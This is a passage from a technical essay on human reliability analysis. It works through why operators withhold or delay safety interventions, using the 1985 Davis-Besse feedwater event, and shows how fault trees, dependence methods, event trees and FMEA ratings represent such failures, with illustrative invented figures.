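
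The ratio of 1 to 5 is invented, and an operator who expected to be in the building when the vessel burst would surely rate an accident as much worse. The rule also assumes that a stop brings her the same loss whether or not the alarm is real. If four-fifths of that loss is blame that she would escape when the alarm was real, her threshold falls to 0.22, but she still waits.

The rule can be used to compare remedies. A quench button in the control room would raise s to about 0.95 but lower the operator's threshold only to 0.21. Even an intervention that never failed would leave it at 0.2. Halving what she stands to lose from a stop would lower it to 0.13, and cutting that loss by two-thirds would lower it to 0.09, which is low enough for her to act. Alternatively, the plant could improve the alarm until about three in ten alarms were real.

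Under the same rule, the operator is sometimes right to ignore the alarm. If only one alarm in fifty were real, a quench would on average cost the plant 200,000 dollars and save it 150,000. The plant would then have no good reason to blame operators who ignored the alarm, and would need a better alarm or a cheaper way of intervening.

People in control rooms don't do this arithmetic, and nobody could estimate p precisely while an alarm was sounding. The calculation is more useful to a designer, who can estimate how often the alarm is false and what each person stands to lose from a stop, then judge whether the two are likely to make operators wait.

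### Waiting uses up the time available

An operator who is not yet sure enough to act can keep watching the temperature and act later, but each minute of waiting leaves less time to respond. In the reactor, waiting three minutes cuts the available time from 8 minutes to 5, while a typical response takes 6, so the chance of being late rises from 0.24 to about 0.68.

Because waiting makes the quench less likely to work, it also raises the threshold for acting.

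| Minutes spent waiting | Chance of being late | Chance that the quench works | Plant's threshold | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.063 | 0.63 |

An operator who wanted to be 27% sure before quenching at the start would have to be 63% sure after three minutes. The temperature may have risen enough by then to convince her. If it has not, she will see less reason than before to ruin the batch, because the quench will probably be too late anyway.

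Some waiting is still worthwhile. Suppose that a second temperature reading would show for certain whether the alarm was real, and that one alarm in ten is. The plant's average loss per alarm under different policies would be:

| Policy | Average loss per alarm (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 1,000,000 |
| Quench at every alarm | 450,000 |
| Check for one minute, quench only if the alarm is real | 380,000 |
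| Check for two minutes, quench only if the alarm is real | 520,000 |
| Check for three minutes, quench only if the alarm is real | 700,000 |

Checking before quenching costs less on average than quenching immediately if the check takes one minute, but not if it takes two. The result depends on the size of the loss too. If the plant put the cost of a burst at 20 million dollars, perhaps because it could kill people, quenching at every alarm would cost 700,000 on average and the one-minute check 740,000, so the check would no longer be worth making. Waiting is also less attractive than these figures suggest, because a real second reading would leave some doubt.

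So "check before you act" is good advice only if the check is quick and decisive. An operator who waits without deciding what evidence she needs or when she will stop waiting can easily use up the whole eight minutes.

### Davis-Besse, 1985

On the night of 9 June 1985, a shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had to make a real decision of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs what happened from plant records and interviews with the crew.

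Davis-Besse has two steam generators, which cool the reactor by boiling water and need a steady supply of this "feedwater". They still need it after the reactor shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. That night the plant lost its main feedwater and then its emergency feedwater.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps stops |
| 1:35:30 | The reactor shuts down automatically; valves then close without cause and cut off steam to the other main pump |
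| About 1:40 | Main feedwater stops flowing |
| 1:41 | An operator presses the wrong buttons and shuts emergency feedwater out of both steam generators; both emergency pumps then trip |
| 1:42 | The supervisor corrects the error, but two valves fail to reopen |
| 1:44 | The crew has tried everything it can from the control room; staff leave to restart equipment by hand |
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators now meet the procedure's definition of "dry", so the crew should start feed-and-bleed cooling |
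| 1:51:30 | A spare electric pump delivers the first water |
| 1:53:22 | The first emergency pump delivers water, and the second follows at 1:54:46 |

Feed-and-bleed would cool the reactor without the steam generators, and the crew could start it without leaving the control room. The supervisor knew that all feedwater had gone. He had realised before the steam generators were dry that feed-and-bleed might be necessary, and simulator training had made him confident that it would work.

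Feed-and-bleed was also very unattractive. The crew would have to lock open a relief valve and several vents, which would breach one of the plant's barriers against radioactivity and spill radioactive coolant inside the containment building. Even if everything went well, cleaning up would keep the plant shut for days. The supervisor understood these economic consequences, and one of the operators called the procedure a drastic action.

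A reactor operator recommended feed-and-bleed to the supervisor twice, including when the coolant leaving the reactor reached 591°F, compared with a normal temperature of about 550°F after a shutdown. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for feed-and-bleed if an emergency pump was not cooling one of the steam generators within a minute. The supervisor held off and waited for the staff in the pump rooms. Water returned a little over two and a half minutes after the procedure had called for feed-and-bleed, and the reactor suffered no major damage.

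This counts as a withheld intervention even though the feedwater returned. The supervisor held back while his crew worked on a cheaper intervention that would make the expensive one unnecessary.

Cost was one reason he waited. The investigators found that he also believed feedwater was about to return and did not recognise that the plant had already met the procedure's criterion for requiring feed-and-bleed. He later called feed-and-bleed "a pretty drastic step" and said he had wanted to wait until the procedure required it.

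His instruments made this hard to see. The procedure defined a steam generator as dry when its water level fell below 8 inches, or its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so the bottom 8 inches took up about 3% of its scale. No recorder in the control room showed whether the pressure was falling, and a computer display designed to show these trends was already out of order before the event began. The supervisor also spent part of the time on the telephone, which delayed the decision further.

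No one can say how long he would have waited if a clear display had shown him that both steam generators were dry. He said that he would have started feed-and-bleed if it came to that, and he may well have done so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigators nevertheless concluded that operators are naturally reluctant to start anything that could lead to a long shutdown or other major economic loss. They expected operators to discuss every option and take time to confirm the need first, and they warned that crews at other plants might behave the same way. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one supervisor, especially since two of his colleagues were urging him to start feed-and-bleed, but his own account supports it.

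### Was the supervisor right to wait?

The threshold rule needs care here because the supervisor was sure that the fault was real but unsure whether feedwater would come back in time. He was also choosing between acting now and acting later, since he could still use feed-and-bleed while he waited. Waiting was reasonable if recovery was likely within a few minutes and feed-and-bleed would work just as well afterwards.

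The recovery was less certain than he thought. Operators could start the spare electric pump with a single switch in the control room until January 1985, when the plant isolated it. Putting it back into service then meant opening four valves and fitting fuses in different places. Other operators who had walked through the job needed 15 to 20 minutes, but the assistant shift supervisor did it in about 4.

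Two operators at the emergency pumps were attempting a task that neither had done before. They thought they had opened the steam valves, but the valves were still closed. One was so anxious not to damage his valve that he did not turn the handwheel hard enough to open it. A more experienced colleague arrived and used a wrench. The investigators judged that the two might well have failed without such help.

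The crew and the plant's management believed they could wait about 30 minutes before acting to keep the reactor core covered with water. A 1981 draft study by Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, estimated that without any action the core would begin to uncover about 37 minutes after the loss of all feedwater. Action at 30 minutes could prevent this, but in every successful case the spare electric pump was also running. Without that pump, opening the relief valve and starting both pumps that feed the reactor's cooling circuit would only delay the point at which the core began to uncover to somewhat over an hour.

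The supposed 30-minute margin therefore depended on a pump that was out of service when the emergency began. The study assumed a reactor at full power and an immediate loss of feedwater, whereas Davis-Besse had been running at 90% power and kept some feedwater for several minutes after the shutdown, so the true margin was probably longer than the study's. The supervisor also made the decision well within it. But if the spare pump had stayed out of service, a crew that waited the full 30 minutes might have started feed-and-bleed too late for it to work.

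A later training chapter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), cites a calculation that, given the failures that occurred, the most important sequence leading to core damage had a probability of about 0.0047, or roughly 1 in 200. That sequence includes a failure of feed-and-bleed, which, according to the chapter, the supervisor's hesitancy could have led to. One of the chapter's learning objectives is for trainees to state why a supervisor might be reluctant to use feed-and-bleed.

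The supervisor's decision to wait saved the plant from spilling coolant into its containment. A short wait was defensible given what he knew. It would have been easier to defend if he had set a time limit, which is roughly what the superintendent had suggested.

### How human reliability analysis treats reluctance

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA calculation for feed-and-bleed, described earlier, left out the action's downsides for the plant. A related method, the version of IDHEAS that Xing and colleagues developed for the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, addresses them more directly. It covers emergencies that begin while a nuclear reactor is running at power.

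This method includes a failure called "Delay Implementation", in which the crew understands the state of the plant and knows what to do but puts it off until it is too late. Xing and colleagues say the crew may delay because it hopes to avoid an action with unfavourable economic consequences, or because it misjudges how long the action will take or how much time is left. They separate this deliberate delay from forgetting to act and from failing to check a reading often enough, because the causes differ.

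The analyst works through a decision tree with three branch points. At the first, reluctance exists only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Does the plant let operators use discretion over how quickly they carry out procedures?
- Does the action have a downside, such as a long shutdown or damage to the plant?
- Does the crew believe that it has a viable alternative, such as a system that is about to recover?

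The second branch point is whether the crew is likely to overestimate how much time it has, for example because the accident develops faster than those in its training. The third is whether further cues, such as a second alarm at a lower level, could still prompt the crew to act. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such a cue may deserve less credit with a reluctant crew than with one that has only misjudged the time. A panel of experts estimated the probability of failure for each path through the tree.

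A crew may be reluctant to begin a last-resort response, such as feed-and-bleed, injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid into a boiling-water reactor, or cooling a plant with impure water.

Two other failures that the method lists bear on withheld interventions. "Choose Inappropriate Strategy" covers a crew that picks the wrong one of several permitted options, perhaps because the right one would complicate a later restart. "Critical Data Dismissed/Discounted" covers a crew that has the correct reading but leaves it out of its assessment, possibly because it considers the instrument unreliable. Xing and colleagues give the example of a valve known to leak. Its flow indicator shows flow even when the valve is closed, so operators learn to disregard it and still disregard it when the valve really is open. Xing and colleagues say that this sort of failure occurred in the Three Mile Island accident.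 In terms of the threshold rule, a history of false readings has lowered p.

This is clearly better than a single box labelled "operator fails to respond", because it leads the analyst to consider the action's downsides and what the crew might be hoping for. But it fits some important cases badly, including Davis-Besse. "Delay Implementation" applies only to a crew that knows the critical value has been reached. The supervisor at Davis-Besse did not know, so an analyst who followed the definition strictly would look for the cause in the poor instruments and might leave out his reluctance. The investigation found that both the instruments and the reluctance mattered. They probably reinforced each other, because a supervisor who would rather not act has less reason to look for evidence that he must.

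The requirement that all three answers be yes is also open to question. If a plant's policy is to follow procedures without delay, the analyst may assume that nobody will be reluctant to intervene. That seems safe only where people follow the policy even when doing so is expensive, and a written policy can't prove that they do.

Xing and colleagues argue that a crew with a valid procedure would have no reason to delay unless it saw an alternative. This is plausible for trained nuclear crews who have already confirmed the emergency, but less so for the illustrative reactor. An operator who thinks the alarm is probably false has no alternative in mind, because she doubts that any remedy is needed. If nine alarms in ten are false, she waits, because the 10% chance that the alarm is real is below her threshold of 0.27. An analyst using the tree would nevertheless record no reluctance. To apply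 the method to such a plant, the analyst would need to add a question about whether the operator is likely to believe the alarm strongly enough to intervene.

### When stopping is the mistake

Holding back can be safer than intervening. The operator who pressed the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse had learned to start safety systems by hand whenever he saw they were about to start automatically, a practice another operator compared to preventive medicine. On the night of the event, the automatic signal for one steam generator came four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and the signal for the other came five seconds after. His intervention could have gained almost nothing, and it shut emergency feedwater out of both steam generators.

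The investigators regarded the practice as normally sound but said that the operator could make a mistake each time. They also blamed the panel, which was behind the main console and had small buttons near the floor and unclear labels. The operator had never used it before. They judged that the error would have had little effect if the valves and pumps had worked, since the supervisor corrected it in about a minute. Even so, an analysis that considered only the danger of acting too late would have missed this error.

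Unnecessary stops also do harm when nobody makes a mistake. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) discusses systems that predict when industrial equipment will fail. These systems often give false alarms when a plant first introduces them, and staff who took every alarm seriously would carry out many unnecessary repairs.

Herrmann describes a plant operator who deliberately ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and wants to find out whether the prediction is right. Holding back is sensible here because the spare makes L small, which raises the threshold for acting, and because she learns how far to trust the next warning. The reactor operator can't test an alarm this way, because the vessel would burst if the alarm were real.

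Herrmann uses the word "intervention" only for temporary actions. If the reactor operator could pause the feed, she could act on a much weaker suspicion. Suppose a pause cost the plant 5,000 dollars and worked as often as the quench. The plant's threshold for acting would fall from 0.027 to below 0.001. If the operator's own loss from acting fell in the same proportion, her threshold would drop from 0.27 to about 0.007, and she would pause the feed even if only one alarm in a hundred were real.

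## How does a failed intervention enter a fault tree?

The simplest fault tree for the illustrative reactor had a single box for the operator, joined to the cooling fault by an AND gate. To find out why the operator might fail and how often the vessel would burst, an analyst can replace that box with the four types of failed intervention.

### Building the tree

The AND gate stays at the top. The analyst puts an OR gate under "intervention fails" because any one of the four failures is enough to cause it.

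```
Vessel bursts
  AND
   |-- Cooling fails while the feed continues (F)
   |-- Intervention fails
         OR
          |-- Missed (M)
          |-- Withheld (W)
          |-- Late (L)
          |-- Ineffective (I)
```

In symbols:

burst = F AND (M OR W OR L OR I)

This tree has four minimal cut sets, each of which pairs the cooling fault with one type of failed intervention.

Events under an OR gate usually have no order, but each of these failures can happen only if the earlier stages succeeded. The analyst therefore gives each box a conditional probability, which is the chance of that failure among people who got through those stages.

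Suppose the cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator misses the problem with probability 0.05. If she notices it, she withholds the quench with probability 0.20, because of the cost and doubt already described. If she decides to act, she is too late with probability 0.24, the figure from the timing calculation. If she acts in time, the quench is ineffective with probability 0.02. All these inputs are invented or rest on invented response times.

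The intervention succeeds only if she gets through all four stages, so

P(intervention fails) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.76 × 0.98) = 0.43

burst rate = 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043 a year

That is about one burst every 23 years. The contributions of the four failures are:

| Failure | Chance if the earlier stages went well | Share of all cooling faults | Bursts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
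| Withheld | 0.20 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.190 | 0.0190 |
| Late | 0.24 | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.182 | 0.0182 |
| Ineffective | 0.02 | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.76 × 0.02 = 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| Total | | 0.434 | 0.0434 |

Adding the four conditional probabilities gives 0.51, which is too high because the sum applies the 0.24 chance of lateness to every operator, including those who never noticed the alarm or had already decided to keep the batch. These probabilities are too large to add safely, since adding works only when they are small.

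Each conditional probability also has to come from people who reached that stage of the intervention. The 0.24, for example, describes operators who decided to quench. If an analyst estimated it from all alarms, including those nobody answered, the tree would count missed and withheld interventions twice.

An analyst with no data might skip this analysis and assign "operator fails" a probability of 0.1, which seems cautious. The burst rate would then be 0.010 a year, or once a century. If the company would tolerate one burst in fifty years, the plant would meet that limit with the assumed probability but miss it by a wide margin with the calculated one. The single box also wouldn't show that the failures come mainly from the decision and the time limit.

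Splitting the box lets an operator who knows the plant dispute the 0.20 for withheld interventions separately from the 0.24, which she could hardly do with a combined figure of 0.1. It does not make the inputs correct, and in a real plant the 0.20 would rest largely on judgement.

### Choosing what to fix

Eliminating late interventions would prevent more failures than eliminating withheld ones, even though withheld interventions cause slightly more bursts in the table. The chance of a failed intervention would fall from 0.43 to 0.26 if no operator acted late, and to 0.29 if none withheld action. About a quarter of the operators whom the plant persuades to act would still act too late, while those who are no longer late face only the small risk of an ineffective quench. For the same reason, an alarm that nobody missed would prevent only three failures in a hundred, although operators miss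 five.

Suppose that a redesign puts a quench button in the control room, which lowers the chance of lateness to 0.04, and that the plant also stops penalising operators for false alarms, which lowers the chance of withholding to 0.05. Then

P(intervention fails) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 0.15

and the burst rate is 0.015 a year, or about one in 66 years. The button alone would lower the failure probability by 0.15 and the change in policy alone by 0.11, but together they lower it by 0.28. Each makes the other more useful, because the extra people who decide to act now have a quick way of doing it.

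The calculation assumes that these newly willing operators are as quick as everyone else, but they may well be slower. If they took two minutes longer to decide, about 15% of them would be late even with the button, and the overall failure probability would be 0.17 instead of 0.15. That increase is small, but with the old panel the same delay would make half of them late.

A fault tree for a burst also leaves out what the remedy costs. If only one alarm in ten is real, this plant has about nine false alarms for every cooling fault, or 0.9 a year. Operators who hold back less often when an alarm is real will presumably also hold back less often when it is false, and would ruin roughly one more good batch every eight years. At 200,000 dollars a batch, that is a low price for fewer bursts, but an analyst has to calculate it separately.

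### One fault that defeats both sides of the gate

An AND gate offers protection only if the events below it have separate causes. Suppose that the network which controls the cooling pump also carries the quench command, whether it comes from the local panel or from the new button. About 0.01 times a year, the network fails in a way that stops the cooling, leaves the feed running and disables both quench controls. The tree needs another branch for this network fault, N:

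burst = N OR [F AND (M OR W OR L OR I)]

N forms a minimal cut set by itself, so if N occurs, the vessel bursts even if the operator notices the alarm at once, understands it perfectly and presses the button within a minute.

| | Local panel, old policy | Control-room button, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fault and failed intervention | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Network fault | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total bursts a year | 0.053 | 0.025 |

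The redesign removes about two-thirds of the bursts that involve a failed intervention and none of those the network causes, so the network's share of the total rises from about a fifth to two-fifths. No further work on alarms, training or incentives can bring the total below 0.010.

An analyst can easily miss such an event by entering it under two names. One branch of the tree might contain "network fault stops cooling", at 0.01 a year, and another "quench command does not arrive", with an estimated probability of 1 in 1,000. If the analyst treats them as independent, their product is 0.00001 a year, which is a thousand times too low because the network fault also blocks the command. Giving a cause the same name wherever it appears prevents this error, because the analyst or the software can then reduce N AND N to N, where N is the network fault.

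The plant could instead connect the button directly to the quench valve. A network fault would then be one more way to lose cooling, but the operator could still intervene, so it would add only 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 bursts a year. This works only if the alarm also bypasses the network, since otherwise the operator wouldn't know to press the button. A cheaper option is to connect only the old local panel directly and keep it as a fallback. But an operator who first lost a minute to a dead button would have about a 0.35 chance of acting too late at the panel. Network faults would then cause about 0.004 bursts a year, which is better than 0.010 but well above the 0.0015 with a directly connected button.

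Engineers have repeatedly overestimated the independence of their safeguards. Thomas cites the Fukushima accident, in which a common cause disabled both the off-site power and the backup diesel generators. He also cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers originally believed that a booster joint's primary and backup seals were independent, though low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both.

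Human failures can also share a cause. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air instead of through the prescribed venting system. Thomas points out that supervisors had advocated this bypass, which made startup much faster and had worked many times. An analyst who assigned each operator an independent chance of breaking the procedure would have badly misjudged the risk, because everyone working under those supervisors had the same reason to break it.

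### When one person fails, will the next one?

Suppose the redesigned plant adds a second human safeguard. If nobody has started a quench by minute 5, another alarm calls the shift supervisor, who has his own button. Assessed alone and given the full eight minutes, he would fail one time in ten. Multiplying the operator's failure probability by his gives 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. If we ignore the network fault, bursts would fall tenfold, to 0.0015 a year.

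That result is too optimistic, because the supervisor gets involved only when the operator has not acted. By then he has less time, and he may also assume that she had a reason to leave the reactor alone. *Modeling and Quantification of Team Performance in Human Reliability Analysis* (Joe and Boring, 2014) notes that risk models usually count success at the level of the crew, so one person's mistake does not matter if a colleague corrects it. But several members of a crew can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same information, or a colleague may see the error and keep quiet. The paper cites the crash of Korean Air flight 801, which the writer Malcolm Gladwell attributed to a first officer and navigator who would not challenge their captain's mistake.

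Human reliability analysts call this problem dependence. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's current method for it. The analyst takes two human failures in order of occurrence and asks how the first changes the conditions for the second. Five kinds of link can matter: the two actions serve the same function or use the same system, occur close together in time, involve the same people, happen in the same place, or follow the same procedure. If none applies, the probability of the second failure is unchanged.

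If a link does apply, the analyst works through a list of its possible effects and can dismiss any that would not occur in practice. For example, a crew that has trained for the later action in scenarios where the earlier one fails will not find the situation unfamiliar. Each effect that remains has a penalty, P_d, and the dependent probability is

P(second fails | first failed) = 1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P_d1) × (1 − P_d2) × …

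where P₂ is the probability that the second person would fail if nothing had gone wrong before.

For the supervisor, two effects seem to apply. The operator's inaction may bias him towards thinking the alarm false, for which the lowest penalty is 0.05. He also has five minutes left and needs about three. The penalty for lost time depends on the ratio of time available to time required:

| Time available ÷ time required | Penalty |
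|---|---|
| More than 4 | Negligible |
| 3 to 4 | 0.001 |
| 2 to just under 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 0.1 |
| Less than 1 | 1 (certain failure) |

His ratio is about 1.7, so the penalty is 0.1, and

P(supervisor fails | operator failed) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.23

The probability that both fail is now 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.035, so the vessel bursts about 0.0035 times a year. The second safeguard is still well worth having, but it is less than half as effective as the simple multiplication implied. If the operator's inaction completely misled the supervisor about the situation, the method's penalty would be 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the supervisor would fail 43% of the time.

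Kichline and colleagues intend this calculation as a quick screening step and provide a more detailed one for important cases. The screening values are rough because they can change with a half-minute difference in the supervisor's response time, and nobody can estimate that time so precisely. If he needed two and a half minutes instead of three, his ratio would reach 2, the time penalty would drop from 0.1 to 0.01, and his failure probability would fall from 0.23 to 0.15.

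The guidance treats some pairs of failures as completely dependent, meaning that the second is certain once the first has happened. This applies if both actions follow the same procedure, the first fails because that procedure is wrong or ambiguous, and nobody has an opportunity to catch the problem in between. A success between the two failures breaks the dependence if it is relevant, for example because the same crew carried it out and had to correct its understanding of the plant to do so. A technician's success elsewhere on the site might not correct a control room crew's misunderstanding of the emergency.

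### Putting the shared cause in the tree

The NRC's guidance starts from minimal cut sets that the analyst has already found. This is a lot of work in a full model of a nuclear plant. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports that traditional methods produce thousands to tens of thousands of combinations of human failures. Analysts presume that the failures in each combination are fully dependent unless they can show otherwise, and the results are often too pessimistic for the effort. A change to the plant model may force them to repeat much of the work.

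The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American industry's research body, published an alternative in 2025. Analysts using this method identify what could make a group of human actions fail together and enter that cause in the fault tree as a separate event. They place the event under an OR gate beside each human failure it could cause. Analysts already treat a defect that could disable several pumps at once in much the same way. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of each human failure: failure for reasons specific to that action, failure from a known shared cause, and failure from shared causes that nobody has identified.

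For the reactor, the obvious known cause is that the operator and the supervisor answer to the same manager, who hates losing batches. Suppose that this pressure would make both of them hold back in 2% of emergencies. The analyst takes that 2% out of each person's own failure probability, so as not to count it twice, which leaves about 0.13 for the operator and 0.08 for the supervisor. Then

P(both fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.13 × 0.08 = 0.03

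Two-thirds of that comes from the shared cause. A better display for the supervisor would hardly affect that portion, but adding a second person who reports to someone else might remove most of it. The NRC's screening formula gives a similar total for the reactor, mostly because of the numbers chosen, but it does not lead as directly to this remedy.

The allowance for unidentified causes sets a minimum probability for a combination of human failures. Without it, three failures with a probability of 1 in 100 each could be given a combined probability of one in a million, and few people would believe that a real crew was that reliable. EPRI's method adds this minimum to the fault tree as a single event, placed beside almost every human failure that can occur after an accident begins.

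Thornsbury and colleagues work through an example in which operators must protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. If the seals lose their own cooling, they can fail and leak. Seven actions help prevent this, and operators have between 10 and 30 minutes for each. The chance that the crew's thinking goes wrong ranges from 1.4 in 10,000 to 270 in 10,000, depending on the action.

One way to estimate the shared cause is to take the lowest of these figures, 0.00014, because anything that defeats all seven actions must defeat the most reliable one. Under the method, analysts should do this only when the figures are similar and describe the same sort of failure. As a first check, the figures should differ by no more than a factor of ten. Here they differ by a factor of almost 200, so the analysts look for a shared mechanism directly. They consider missing or misleading instruments, inattention,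 a skipped step and several others, and find none that could plausibly affect all seven actions. The remaining possibility is that the crew is busy with the wrong problem. For actions with less than an hour available, the recommended value for this is 0.0005.

Gunter and colleagues compare the 0.0005 with an older method's range of 0.000465 to 0.017 for combinations of the same actions. The new figure is close to the bottom of that range and up to 34 times lower than the older values. It may be more realistic, but both it and the older range are calculated rather than measured. The 0.0005 is a recommended default that depends little on the details of this plant. Thornsbury and colleagues derive it from earlier guidance by raising a value of 0.00001 to 0.00005 for caution, then multiplying by ten because extra staff may not arrive within an hour. They mention a real precedent, a fire at the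 H. B. Robinson nuclear plant during which the crew ignored cooling for the seals.

The example also leaves out deliberate violations, because the plant has run for more than 30 years with well-controlled procedures and communication. That may be reasonable for an action that protects pump seals, but an analyst should look much more carefully at shared reluctance to act when the action would shut a plant down for weeks or ruin its product.

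Outside reviewers examined EPRI's method in spring 2026. They saw no fundamental flaw but made 11 findings, and asked for better documentation of the method's technical basis and more testing for external hazards such as earthquakes. In July 2026, EPRI's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, a register of methods and their review status, listed work on the findings as still under way. Two power companies are leading trials this year.

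### Learning from the first failure

A colleague's failure can also be evidence about the conditions that both people face. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, propose to calculate its effect with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which evidence about one event changes the probabilities of others. If Z is a condition that affects both people, such as a confusing procedure, and z stands for each state it can be in, then

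P(B fails | A failed) = Σ P(B fails | Z = z) × P(Z = z | A failed)

In the reactor example, Z could be the pressure to save batches. Suppose it is strong on 20% of shifts. The operator fails with probability 0.43 when the pressure is strong and 0.08 when it is weak, which averages 0.15. The supervisor fails with probability 0.30 or 0.05, which averages 0.10. If the operator has failed, the chance that this is a high-pressure shift rises from 0.20 to 0.57, because such shifts account for 0.086 of her total failure probability of 0.15. The supervisor's failure probability therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.57 × 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.05, or about 0.19, even though the operator's failure has no effect on him in this calculation.

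Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the first failure worsens conditions, for instance by adding stress or using up time. The supervisor faces both problems, so 0.19 is probably too low for him.

Their approach can also lower the estimated probability of failure. When they apply it to a crew that must open steam relief valves by hand after a nuclear plant has lost all AC power, success in the earlier task reduces the estimated chance of failure in the later one. Kichline and colleagues say that current practice gives no such credit. Omitting it is cautious but discards information. The drawback of the Bayesian network is that it needs a probability for every state of every condition, and for conditions as hard to quantify as management pressure, those would mostly be guesses.

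### Order, timing and changing beliefs

A cut set lists events but not when they happen. Suppose the cooling fails and the supply of quench liquid then loses pressure. If the pressure drops at minute 3, the button is useless before the typical operator has pressed it. A drop at minute 9 would usually do no harm, because the vessel would already be full of cold liquid. The fault tree contains the same pair of events in both cases. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by defining the event narrowly, as "supply fails before the quench takes effect", but must first realise that the order matters.

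Event trees represent order directly. Thomas traces them to an American reactor safety study of 1974, whose analysts found that a complete fault tree for a nuclear plant was too large to be practical. An event tree starts with a fault and runs forward in time, branching into success and failure at each safeguard. Analysts can examine each failure with a smaller fault tree. For the reactor, the event tree would branch at noticing, deciding, acting in time and reaching a safe state. With the same inputs it gives the same 0.43, and many people will find it easier to read because the conditional probabilities appear in the order they apply.

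It can also give different probabilities to different paths. Suppose half the operators who decide to quench at the old panel do so promptly, and half wait two more minutes for another temperature reading. Those who act promptly are still late with probability 0.24, and those who wait are late with probability 0.50. The average is 0.37, which raises the burst rate from 0.043 to 0.053 a year. A fault tree could include the 0.37 in its "late" box, but the analyst would have to calculate it elsewhere, and a reader would not see that the delay came from checking the temperature.

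The same technique works for smaller steps. Joe and Boring draw an event tree for three-way communication, in which a speaker gets a colleague's attention and gives a message, the colleague repeats it, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. A plant that required operators to ask permission to quench would need branches like these, since a misheard request could waste several minutes.

An event tree still reduces each human action to success or failure. Thomas objects that this removes the context that explains why people act as they do, and that neither fault trees nor event trees can represent feedback. At Three Mile Island, he says, the operators' own interactions with the plant reinforced their mistaken belief that it was not losing coolant. Operators' beliefs can also change between emergencies. If a run of false alarms raised the reactor operator's chance of holding back from 0.20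 to 0.40, the burst rate with the old panel would rise to 0.058 a year without any change to the equipment. A tree drawn when the plant opened would still use 0.20 and so understate the burst rate.

Dynamic models let such quantities change as the accident unfolds. Cheng and colleagues build their network into Phoenix, a human reliability method that links a diagram of the accident sequence to a crew response tree, which follows the interaction between crew and plant. Fault trees then break each failed task into failures to collect information, decide or act, and a Bayesian network connects these failures to conditions such as stress and workload. The same action can therefore have a different failure probability on each path. A full simulation goes further and runs the plant and crew together in small time steps, branching whenever the crew could plausibly do something else.

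These models need much more information than a static tree, including how quickly stress builds up or a belief changes, and nobody has measured those rates for most plants. For a system as simple as the example reactor, a simulation would probably be a waste of effort. An event tree with a separate branch for operators who stop to check, along with a fixed date for reviewing the 0.20 figure, would cover most of what matters.

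## How does an FMEA record a failed intervention?

In an FMEA, the operator usually appears only as an existing control, as in the illustrative reactor's row for the coolant pump. Suppose the analyst, using scales of 1 to 10, gives the burst a severity of 9 and the pump failure an occurrence of 4. The alarm is loud and reliable, so the analyst gives it a detection rating of 2, where a low number is good. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

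9 × 4 × 2 = 72

The highest possible risk priority number is 1,000. If the company acted only on rows above 100, it would take no action on this one, even though the intervention fails 43 times in 100.

### What the detection rating measures

Some worksheets rate how likely a failure is to be detected while the system is running. In an example scale from Accendo Reliability (2018), a 10 means that nobody can detect the failure in service, a 7 that planned offline tests may find it, and a 4 that online testing or monitoring most likely will. Such a scale doesn't account for the time left to respond, so an alarm that gives the operator eight seconds can get the same good score as one that gives eight minutes.

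Other definitions are broader. Durivage, in *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, describes detection as the probability that a control, which may be an alert or warning, will eliminate, mitigate or catch the defect. An alarm can catch a defect without mitigating it, so an analyst who takes the "or" literally can still give the reactor's alarm a 2. An analyst who rated the whole response, from the alarm to the quench, might choose 5 or 6, which would raise the priority number to 180 or 216 for the same plant and operator.

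In a design FMEA, the detection rating usually covers instead how well the manufacturer can find a failure or its cause before handing the product to the customer, as Balboena Bregalda (2023) explains in *FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity*, a thesis about the car industry. The controls include function tests and endurance tests. For the reactor, the analyst would ask whether a bench test would expose a weak coolant pump before the plant opened. The alarm and the operator don't belong in that column, so a pump with excellent tests could score 2 without anyone having considered what happens if it stops during a night shift.

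An analyst therefore needs to determine which meaning a worksheet uses before interpreting its scores. Neither meaning covers whether a person can and will act in time.

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

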